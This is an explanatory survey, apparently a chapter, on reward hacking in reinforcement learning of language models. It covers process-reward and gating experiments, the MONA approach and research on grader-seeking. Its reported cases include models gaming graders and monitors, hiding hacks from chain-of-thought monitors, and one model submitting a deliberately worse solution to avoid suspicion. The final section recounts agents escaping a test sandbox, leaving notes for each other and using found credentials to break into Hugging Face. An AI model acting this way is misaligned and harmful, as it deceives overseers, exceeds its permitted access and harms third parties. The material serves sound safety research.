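In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using the lowest step score as the only reward. Within 100 training steps the reward reached 1.0, while accuracy fell to 0 percent. The model answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which contains no mistake. The problems were very hard for such a small model, so it had little chance of earning the reward by solving them. Still, the outcome resembles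 that of Li and Shi's command-line experiment, in which a penalty without an outcome reward reduced task success to zero.

The minimum step score had better resisted another attack by Tiwari and colleagues, who searched for meaningless text that would raise the score of a flawed solution. Inserting 100 optimized tokens raised one scorer's average on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The average for the scorer that used the minimum fell from 0.287 to 0.245, perhaps because text that raised one step's score lowered another's. A scoring method that resists tampering with finished solutions can therefore still fail when a model trains against it.

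### Gaming the steps and the answer checker

The credit for a step also depends on the *baseline*, the typical score that the algorithm subtracts to decide whether an attempt was better than usual. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the other attempts' average step score once for every step. If that average is 0.1 and two attempts each have a total score of 0.6, the subtraction leaves 0.3 for an attempt with three steps and −0.6 for one with twelve.

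The software treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the model stopped writing blank lines and gave its whole answer as one step. The scorer could no longer judge the work in stages. Cheng and colleagues solved this by spreading the baseline over tokens, using the maximum permitted length instead of the number of steps. The problem arose because the model, rather than the designer, controlled how the task was divided. An agent that decides where its steps end could similarly place a harmful command inside a long harmless one.

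Training also failed when the researchers doubled the process rewards in a run that used the minimum and rewarded correct answers. At step 361, the program that checked answers began to accept some long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and by step 365 training had collapsed. The researchers tried using a measure of repeated text to find such responses and give them no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. They attribute the collapse to the checker's false positives, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much the doubling contributed. It does show that an outcome reward can restrain process rewards only if its checker is reliable.

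### Paying for good steps only when the result is right

A *gate* removes the reward for good steps that lead nowhere. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used one to train a model that is itself a judge. It receives two long answers to a question, looks up evidence with search tools, and picks the better answer. Its reward is

reward = verdict + λ × tool score if the verdict is right, and 0 otherwise

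A right verdict scores 1, and choosing the right tools scores another 1, which is weighted by λ = 0.5. A right verdict therefore earns a total of 1.5 with the right tools and 1 with the wrong ones. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the search.

Hu and colleagues also trained versions without parts of this reward. When they rewarded only the verdict, the model searched too little and its performance dropped. When they kept the tool score but removed the gate, the model searched far too much, because it earned points for searches even when its verdict was wrong. The full version was right in 91.3 percent of comparisons on their own three test sets. The evidence for over-searching comes from training curves, which do not measure how much accuracy the gate adds.

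*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) measures this for mathematical proofs. Accuracy was 45.7 percent with a strict gate, which gives a wrong proof no reward, 41.3 percent with a softer gate, which allows a wrong proof some reward, and 39.1 percent with no gate. Without a gate, 34.2 percent of wrong proofs got high marks for their reasoning. The order of the accuracy results is as expected, but the test set has only 46 problems, so the gap between the strict gate and no gate is three problems. *HaPRL* (2026) and *StructReward* (2026) use similar gates for models that work with images.

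A gate works less well when a model rarely succeeds, because failed attempts all get the same reward and training has nothing to compare. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt at 41.7 percent of the problems in a standard training set, and still did so at 39.3 percent after a full pass of training. Their method uses step scores only for those problems and the answer checker for the rest. They report accuracy gains of about 12 percent for this model and 20 percent for a smaller one. Because the method compares steps within a group of attempts, a trick that raises all scores equally brings no reward, but a trick that only some attempts use still can.

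A developer can also withdraw the process rewards partway through training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to edit film trailers, which can take more than 60 turns. A Gemini model scored each turn, and another judged the finished work on most of the tasks. At first, the process rewards helped the model use its tools better. Later, the scores for each turn kept rising while the model made redundant tool calls and finished fewer tasks.

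Fading the weight of the process rewards to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 updates preserved the early gains. The overall score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on outcomes alone and 0.284 before training. On the longest type of task, the score was 0.293 with the fading weight, 0.239 with a fixed weight and 0.201 with outcomes alone. Process rewards therefore helped most on the longest tasks, provided they stopped before the model had learned to exploit them.

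### When the way of combining rewards causes the hack

Adding rewards together can lead a model to sacrifice one for the others, even if each reward measures something worthwhile. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8 to 9.0 percent. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong, which earn two points out of three.

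A correct answer with the same format and length would have earned all three points, so the best policy under this reward was still the intended one. But format and length are easier to learn than correctness. Once most attempts in a group have the rewarded format and length but wrong answers, few correct ones remain for training to reinforce. The boat-race models got stuck in their loop in much the same way. After training, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 37.5 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for the untrained model.

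Yuan and colleagues' fix adjusts the reward weights during training. A reward gets more weight if its recent average lags behind the others, if it fluctuates, or if it has stopped improving. Accuracy rose to 60.7 percent, but format compliance fell from 94.4 to 70.2 percent. The damage from equal weights also depended on the training algorithm. Accuracy was 37.5 percent with GRPO, but 52.5 and 54.3 percent with two other algorithms.

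*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, argues that changing the weights just moves the hack elsewhere, and that only a gate removes it. One result from Yuan and colleagues partly supports this. When they fixed the weights at 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other two requirements, accuracy reached only 45.9 percent. At those weights, a wrong answer that meets both other requirements earns 1.5, as much as a correct answer that meets neither. Their adaptive weights did much better, but they compared them only with other weighting schemes, not with a gate.

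### What this means for penalties

Adding a moral penalty to a task reward allows the same kind of trade, because the reward from enough useful steps can outweigh the penalty for a harmful one. Taking the minimum of the moral scores prevents good conduct at one step from cancelling bad conduct at another. But if the developer then adds the task reward to that minimum, a large enough task reward can still outweigh it. To prevent this, the developer has to use the moral score as a gate, so that an episode with an unacceptable step gets no task reward.

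The minimum measures accumulating harm poorly. Suppose a judge gives every skim from the water tank a score of −0.1. The sum is −0.7 for seven skims and −1 for ten, so it at least reflects the amount taken. The minimum is −0.1 whether there is one skim or ten, because a second violation lowers it only if it is worse than the first. The same fault let a gridworld agent break a hundred vases for the same penalty as breaking one.

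When innocent steps set up a harmful one, taking the minimum score helps if the judge recognises the final act as harmful. In the royal-court example, a low score for recommending the wine would also count against befriending the doctor and every innocent step in between. If the judge gives the recommendation a good score too, the whole plot scores well. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current scorers pick up local features, such as fluent wording, and miss global ones, such as whether the work is making progress. One scorer often still gave a solution high marks after the researchers paired it with a different problem. A moral scorer with the same weakness would approve a series of individually acceptable steps even if they led to harm.

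A gate that checks the whole episode for harm could cover both patterns. However, the final check in mathematics usually relies on a known answer or a reference proof, and a check for harm seldom has either. A gate that checks only whether the task succeeded gives no protection, because it also rewards harmful steps that contributed to the success.

A step's score could also reflect its likely later consequences. Liu and colleagues distinguish scorers that judge whether a step is correct from scorers that estimate its chance of leading to a correct answer. A moral scorer of the second type would estimate how likely the episode is to end in harm, much as a critic does in credit assignment, and would have the same difficulty with rare harm.

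## Experiments that limit training to one step at a time

Training usually credits an action with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, however the designer scores each step. Farquhar and colleagues propose *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA), which instead trains each action only on its own reward. That reward includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be.

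In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) interviewed Lindner, one of MONA's inventors, who credited the idea to Paul Christiano's earlier proposal for *approval-directed agents*, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. Lindner added that some researchers once used "process supervision" to mean much the same as MONA, but that the term now usually means rewarding single steps while still training on their sum.

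### The two objectives

When the agent picks its action at step i, the two kinds of training maximize different quantities:

| Training | Quantity to maximize at step i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … to the end of the episode |
| MONA | instantaneous rewardᵢ + approvalᵢ |

The *instantaneous reward* is the reward the environment gives for that step. The *approval* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task.

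A penalty would stop the cleaning robot from setting up a spill only if someone recognized that overfilling the bucket was part of a scheme. MONA requires only that the overseer not rate overfilling the bucket above the alternatives.

The approval can come from a hand-written rule, a model trained on human ratings, or a process as slow as a research project. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the overseer must above all not use what actually happened after the action.

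### What each agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the difference using *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose arrows run from each action to the things it affects. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. The incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that thing, to a quantity that training maximizes.

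Let aᵢ be the action at step i, sᵢ the state it leads to, and rᵢ the reward. Under ordinary training, the path

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

reaches every later reward. The agent therefore has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to the end of the episode. Under MONA, only the instantaneous reward and the approval at step i count. The agent has a control incentive over those two and over sᵢ, but over nothing later.

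This matters for penalties because a penalty is a negative reward. Under ordinary training, an agent can gain from an early action that stops a monitor from noticing a later violation. MONA removes this incentive, but the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. The theorem covers only what training encourages, so a policy could still contain a harmful plan for some other reason.

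MONA also finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect. If the approval equals the future reward that an imperfect expert would collect, MONA does at least as well as the expert, whereas copying the expert could at best match it. In both results, success means collecting the environment's own reward, so if that reward is faulty, approval that forecasts it perfectly would bring back the hack.

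### Writing tests and then code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Both methods received the same supervision at each step and differed only in how far back training carried the rewards.

The first setting was the programming task in which an agent writes its own tests. The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and a set of 1,149 short Python problems, 649 of them for training. In the first step, the model wrote ten tests, and a second copy of Gemini scored each one for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. In the second step, the model wrote a program and received a reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for long code. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement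 through training.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Lindner's example is a counting problem where the only test uses an empty list, so a program that always returns 0 passes. The model's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Across ten runs of each method, MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs. The models tried writing trivial tests under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

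The step reward for good tests was therefore not enough to prevent the hack. One reason may be that it counted only a tenth as much as the reward for code, so the model could gain overall by losing a few marks on the tests if that made the code easier to write. Under MONA the first step has no other reward, so even a small difference in marks can decide which tests the model learns to write. The comparison used only one weight, so it can't show whether a much heavier reward for good tests would also have worked.

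Filan also objected that if the judge scores only correctness, a trivial test does as well as a thorough one, so MONA gives the model no reason to avoid it. Lindner agreed that in this case the outcome would depend on what the model tended to write before training. He thinks the judge also gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions didn't mention them, and argues that a human overseer would do the same. MONA's success here therefore probably depended on this slight preference, though the researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

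### Loan decisions under a monitor

In the second setting, the model decided on invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first summarized the application, and a monitor penalized any reference to nationality, even an indirect one, by up to 1 point. It then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary, and earned a reward if its decision matched the correct label. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the label, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time.

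Both methods kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002 points. Yet the model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, this model's performance dropped sharply, which confirmed that nationality was still influencing its decisions. The same change did not affect the performance of the model trained with MONA, which had reached about the best score possible without nationality.

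From the monitor's record alone, the penalty appeared to have worked perfectly under both methods. Changing the applications revealed the problem because it tested the whole chain, from the application to the final decision.

In one experiment, the researchers reversed the penalty's sign by mistake, which rewarded the model for referring to nationality. With ordinary training, the model still left nationality out of its summaries, and nationality still influenced its decisions. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so it rarely discovered that mentioning it would be rewarded. The experiment shows that a hack can persist alongside a penalty, but it is weak evidence that the penalty taught the model to evade the monitor.

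The researchers also tested whether this hack needed both steps by training the summarizing step while a frozen model made the decisions. They found that ordinary training first produces a hack that needs little coordination between the steps, and later a more profitable one that does need coordination.

MONA did well here partly because the task was easy. Nothing in the first step rewarded a useful summary, but Lindner told Filan that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat whatever seemed relevant. He would expect worse decisions with long applications and short summaries, unless the overseer also scored the summaries for relevance.

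### The camera and the hole

Both language-model tasks had only two steps. To study longer chains, the researchers used a gridworld in which an agent pushes boxes towards a hole. Each box that goes in earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and the agent can score twice.

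The researchers trained another agent to push in exactly one box and used its value function as the approval. Blocking the camera doesn't help that agent score, so the move earns no extra approval. The agent is a safe overseer because it would never carry out the second half of the hack.

The gridworld also let the researchers vary the optimization horizon between one step and the whole episode of 50. In this variant, called *M-step myopia*, training maximizes

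instantaneous rewards over the next M steps + approval at the step after them

Discounting gradually reduces the weight of later rewards, whereas this method cuts them off. When M is above 1, rewards beyond the cut-off still have an indirect effect, because they shape how the agent will act a few steps from now, which affects the rewards inside the current window.

With perfect approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took few steps and eventually from all of them. It switched to this strategy when the horizon was long enough to include both blocking the camera and earning the extra point.

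The researchers then added random errors to the approval. With a short horizon, the agent now often failed at the task because it needed to look further ahead to compensate for the errors. It still did the task and left the camera alone over a range of horizons, which Lindner illustrated as 5 to 15 steps. Larger errors narrowed this range by raising its lower end, because the agent had to plan further ahead to outperform its overseer, but they barely changed the horizon at which hacking began.

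Lindner called this tolerance of errors the most surprising result in the gridworld. But random errors are a mild test, since they are unlikely to favour every step of a particular hack. An overseer who consistently overrates one kind of set-up could do more damage, which Lindner described as an open question. The researchers could also see at what horizon hacking began, while a designer who does not know the hack would have to guess how long a horizon is safe.

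### When approval depends on outcomes

Running the task to improve the overseer's forecasts can undo MONA's protection. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task, a frozen model made the decision after each summary, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. Although training was still limited to one step at a time, nationality influenced the decisions again because the approval carried the later reward back to the earlier step, which MONA is meant to prevent.

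They therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much each depends on outcomes, from the safest to the least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how the action will help if the agent continues | Misses benefits the overseer can't see |
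| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | The forecast may include the profits of a hack without revealing it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | Identical to ordinary training |

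The main experiments with language models used the second method, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases. Under the third method, traders might notice that a summary will lead to a high score and bid up its price. The overseer would then reward the summary without learning that the score depended on nationality.

Under MONA, a penalty given when harm appears has no effect on the earlier action that caused it. The designer could penalize that action by waiting for the harm to appear and then lowering the approval of earlier steps, but the same procedure would also reward the steps that led to an undetected hack.

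### Harms that remain

MONA does not address hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Lindner said that this happened more often with ordinary training than with MONA, and that the researchers suppressed it with the penalty for long code.

MONA also does little to prevent harm that accumulates over many steps. It stops rewarding an early step for the later reward it leads to, but each skim from the water tank is rewarded immediately. The agent therefore stops after seven skims only if the overseer knows how much water is left and gives the eighth a lower reward. MONA relies entirely on the overseer to predict delayed harm.

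The defence also depends on the length of a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps that are shorter, by a safe margin, than the time the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model can neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. On a research task, for example, someone might judge the agent's approach after an hour instead of judging its result after a day. For a very capable agent, the safe length could be short and hard to determine.

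The drawback is that the agent does not learn good strategies whose value its overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have had difficulty producing AlphaGo's 37th move, because the move surprised experts. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example overstates the drawback, because Lee Sedol thought hard about the move when he saw it and the commentators partly understood it. A panel of strong players might therefore have approved of it. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur to measure how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner expects the margin to be large in research, because he often recognizes good proposals he would not have thought of.

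The three settings are also ones where ordinary training reliably finds the hack. It did not in a fourth, which was left out of the main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. With ordinary training they tried various ways of coordinating but went back to bidding up to their limits, which is also how they bid under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the learning set-up, which had longer episodes and two agents changing at once. Training therefore does not always settle on a multi-step hack, even when the hack would earn more reward.

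### Ngo's objections

The researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that one-step training makes the overseer's job much harder and gives little protection. The overseer has to predict the effects of each action instead of waiting to see them. For example, the overseer has to judge an email when the agent sends it, whereas the designer of an ordinary agent can wait for the reply before giving a reward. Ngo concluded that an overseer would probably have to be much more intelligent than the agent.

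As for protection, Ngo pointed out that any approval function M(s, a) can be converted into a reward for ordinary training:

R = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. An agent trained on R over the full horizon values each action at exactly M(s, a), because the future value it adds cancels the amount subtracted in R. Both kinds of training therefore favour the same actions. If the approval accurately reflects distant results, the agent can benefit from planning for those results under either kind of training.

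Ngo illustrated the danger with an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If the later chapters contain propaganda in favour of AI, an overseer who imagines them in enough detail may find them persuasive and approve of the opening, which reinforces the plan. An overseer who can't imagine them in detail avoids the manipulation, but Ngo thinks such an overseer also can't guide an agent through a complicated project such as building a rocket.

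Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied at the time that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan worthwhile, but a small error in approval is unlikely to. Ngo answered that if an overseer wrongly believes a plan will end well, the mistake raises the approval of every step in it.

When Filan raised the novel example, Lindner conceded that a manipulative policy could be optimal under MONA. He argued that training is unlikely to find one, because it changes a policy little by little, and the first step of a manipulative plan would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest step. Most set-up steps look strange, and a puzzled overseer has no reason to rate them highly.

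Filan then narrowed the problem to overseers who foresee the profit from a hack but not the trick behind it. An overseer who does not foresee the profit gives the hack no approval, and neither does one who foresees both the profit and the trick. Lindner thought the problem case was less common than the other two, though he accepted that prediction markets could produce it. Filan's other example was an agent that sets up a company or a program to pursue a goal, when the overseer can tell that it will probably reach the goal but not how. Lindner had no general solution and said that designers have to avoid this kind of approval.

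The experiments are consistent with both positions. In the gridworld, the overseer did not foresee the hack and the agent did not learn it. In the loan task with a frozen decision-maker, the approval included the profit without the explanation, and the hack returned. It is still unclear whether an overseer can foresee enough to guide a long and difficult task without the same thing happening as in the loan task.

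### Advice and later work

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first, because developers could probably still detect reward hacking and correct it before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for a developer who cannot accept even rare disguised failures and does not trust the monitor to find them all. They warned that training against a weak monitor leaves in place the behaviour that the monitor misses.

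Lindner told Filan that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is already a form of MONA, because developers typically optimize one response at a time. He most wanted to see a realistic demonstration with agents that take many steps. He acknowledged that nobody would build a coding agent the way the experiment did, and said that language models had since become much easier to train on tasks with several steps.

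Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the gridworld and first checked the released data from a version that used a neural network. The agent with ordinary training hacked in 91.5 percent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. The agent trained with MONA never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of episodes. This check confirmed the published figures from the original data without repeating the training.

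The new part of the study replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most settings had only one run.

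Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may be due more to the short training than to the overseer. Longer training could improve the agent's performance or bring the hack back. The second classifier also had to learn what the hack looked like, whereas the original approval worked without that information. Even a successful run would therefore not show whether a learned overseer can protect against a hack that nobody has recognized.

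## What reports from the training of leading models show

The researchers knew what the hack was in the camera gridworld before training, but companies that train leading models seldom have that knowledge. They learn of a hack when a monitor flags it or something breaks, then try to work out how training produced it. Their accounts describe real models and, in one case, real damage to another company. However, developers rarely have a second training run that differs only in the suspected cause, and they choose what to publish.

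### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Leading models write out their reasoning before they act. In this text, the *chain of thought*, a model often mentions a shortcut that its final answer conceals, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch more. Developers may also want to penalize the model for what the monitor finds there.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61 percent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. These figures come from Google's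 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Tracking only the terms in the reasoning would have suggested that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the signs in the solutions fairly reflect the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Most hacks apparently still appeared openly in the reasoning, but with fewer of the tracked terms.

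Google also had an approximate control, a comparable run without visible reasoning, in which the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end of training as at the start. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the other run. The comparison does not show whether that pressure also caused the extra hacking, which might have increased anyway.

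In 2025, researchers at OpenAI had deliberately applied the same kind of pressure. They used a second language model to read the reasoning of a model in training, which exposed far more hacks than checking actions and outputs alone. When they added the second model's verdict to the reward, a moderate amount of training improved the behaviour of the model being trained, so a developer who tested the penalty only briefly would have approved it. With heavier training, the model kept hacking but stopped writing about it in its reasoning.

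Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The danger of such penalties may also differ between models. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control the content of its reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist. A model with that ability could presumably learn with less training to leave a hack out of its reasoning.

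### Siding with the grader

A model that stops doing what developers penalize may have learned to avoid the harm, or it may have learned to predict its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. Both habits earn the same reward as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

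Højmark and colleagues changed a model's belief about what its grader prefers and measured the effect on its behaviour. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes the kind of loop its grader supposedly likes, the belief about the grader is driving the choice. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. According to OpenAI, the control was a fictional EU regulation, an authority that the model had little reason to think about.

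The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one capability-focused training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions favoured the grader over the other authorities more than earlier versions did, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the documents put two of the other authorities in conflict, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training.

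One test involved honesty instead of coding style. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late version had broken its promise about 87 percent of the time. The documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both of the early version's figures are well below its original rate. The gap between the columns, which grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, is therefore more informative than any single figure.

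The 9 percent figure is encouraging for someone designing a penalty, because a model that predicted a reward for honesty nearly always did what it said it would. But its honesty depended on that prediction. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may behave badly when no grader is present or when the grader is easy to fool. Further training may not help much, because a model that correctly predicts the grader already receives full reward. When training does catch it misbehaving, it may learn only that the grader checks this kind of case too.

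*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this problem from reward hacking. The boat that circled in the lagoon was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a grader. A programming agent might consider writing code that only recognizes the tests, decide that a grader would notice, and write an honest program instead. That agent is seeking reward without hacking it. An effective penalty could produce such an agent, and because the agent commits no violations, counting them would make the penalty look completely successful.

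Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In terms of the water tank example, it gave up some reward to lower its chance of detection.

Leaving hacks unpenalized also carries a risk, because training that rewards cheating may make a model more attentive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

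It is unclear how widely the o3 result applies. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues studied a single o3 run, and the versions of o3 they tested lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

### Which habits training spreads

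Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during training. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait spread or die out, and tests it on several training set-ups.

A toy policy with one adjustable number, θ, is enough to show one such pressure. Suppose the policy displays a trait with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Attempts with the trait earn A on average and attempts without it earn B, so the average reward is pA + (1 − p)B. A small training step in the direction that raises this average gives

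change in θ = η × p(1 − p) × (A − B)

where η sets the size of the step. The trait spreads if it pays, but slowly while it is rare. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half of all attempts show the trait and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. It is zero for a trait that never appears, such as driving proper laps in the boat-race models.

The same formula helps to explain Google's accident. Here the trait is leaving a hack out of the reasoning. If a penalty F follows 90 percent of openly discussed hacks and 10 percent of silent ones, a silent hack scores on average 0.8F more than an open one. Doubling the penalty makes hacking less rewarding, but it also doubles the push towards silence. Google's model left about 11.2 percent of its hacks out of its reasoning at the start, which makes p(1 − p) about 0.1, so training had plenty of silent hacks to reinforce.

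The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 attempts. If they are all at one task, a shortcut specific to that task gets as much reinforcement as the general habit of working out what the grader checks, and the shortcut will probably become the main strategy if it was more common at the start. If the attempts are split evenly across 100 tasks, each shortcut gets reinforcement from only 100 attempts, while the general habit still gets it from all 10,000.

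An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, supports the same conclusion. Reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it was very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. The boundary between cases where it dominates and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of reward-seeking multiplies the variety of training it needs to dominate by about the same factor.

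Penalizing harm in as many situations as possible makes narrow tricks less useful to an agent. But the agent can still do well across all those situations either by avoiding harm or by predicting what each grader will penalize. Differences in the variety of training situations might also explain why o3 became more reward-seeking and Olmo 3 did not, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### The attack on Hugging Face

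In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. It used ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents instead looked for the answers online. They escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which they guessed might store the answers.

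Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the attack involved about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days. The events leading up to it began two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tries to reach the internet, fails, and leaves a file on a shared server |
| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note on the server asking for a missing file, and others begin to do the same |
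| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, partly with information from these notes |
| 26 June–4 July | Agents take control of the server and use it to exchange findings until it fails |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the server offline, blocks the known weaknesses and resumes the evaluations |
| 8–9 July | Agents find a new way to leave notes and reach the internet again |
| 10–13 July | Agents use login details they found online to enter Hugging Face's systems |
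| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and informs Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, as the software developer Willison sets out.

Some of these steps were obvious violations that a competent judge would have penalized at once. Others, such as writing a short note or creating a folder, were harmless in themselves. The agents also divided the work. One found 14 sets of login details and posted them where agents on separate tasks could use them. A per-episode violation budget would have given each agent a separate allowance, and even a judge who reviewed one agent's entire episode would have missed much of the chain.

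People also had trouble judging the steps. A security alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

An agent earned credit for a correct answer unless the automated grader decided that it had cheated. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so an agent working on one of them had little credit to lose, and disqualification could hardly deter it. Gans and Holden identified this weakness. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

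Agents that could reason for longer also used the message board more. Hard tasks keep agents working longer, so the figures do not cleanly separate the effect of having nothing to lose from that of having more time.

A model does not learn from its score in an evaluation, so the incentives there cannot by themselves explain what the agents did. OpenAI therefore looked back through the models' earlier training and found rewards for similar behaviour. One agent had to rebuild a software library by comparing its own output with that of a hidden original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to publish a post with a specific update time, using an interface that could not set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and also received the reward. In both cases the grader checked the result, which was exactly right.

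OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorized probing became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

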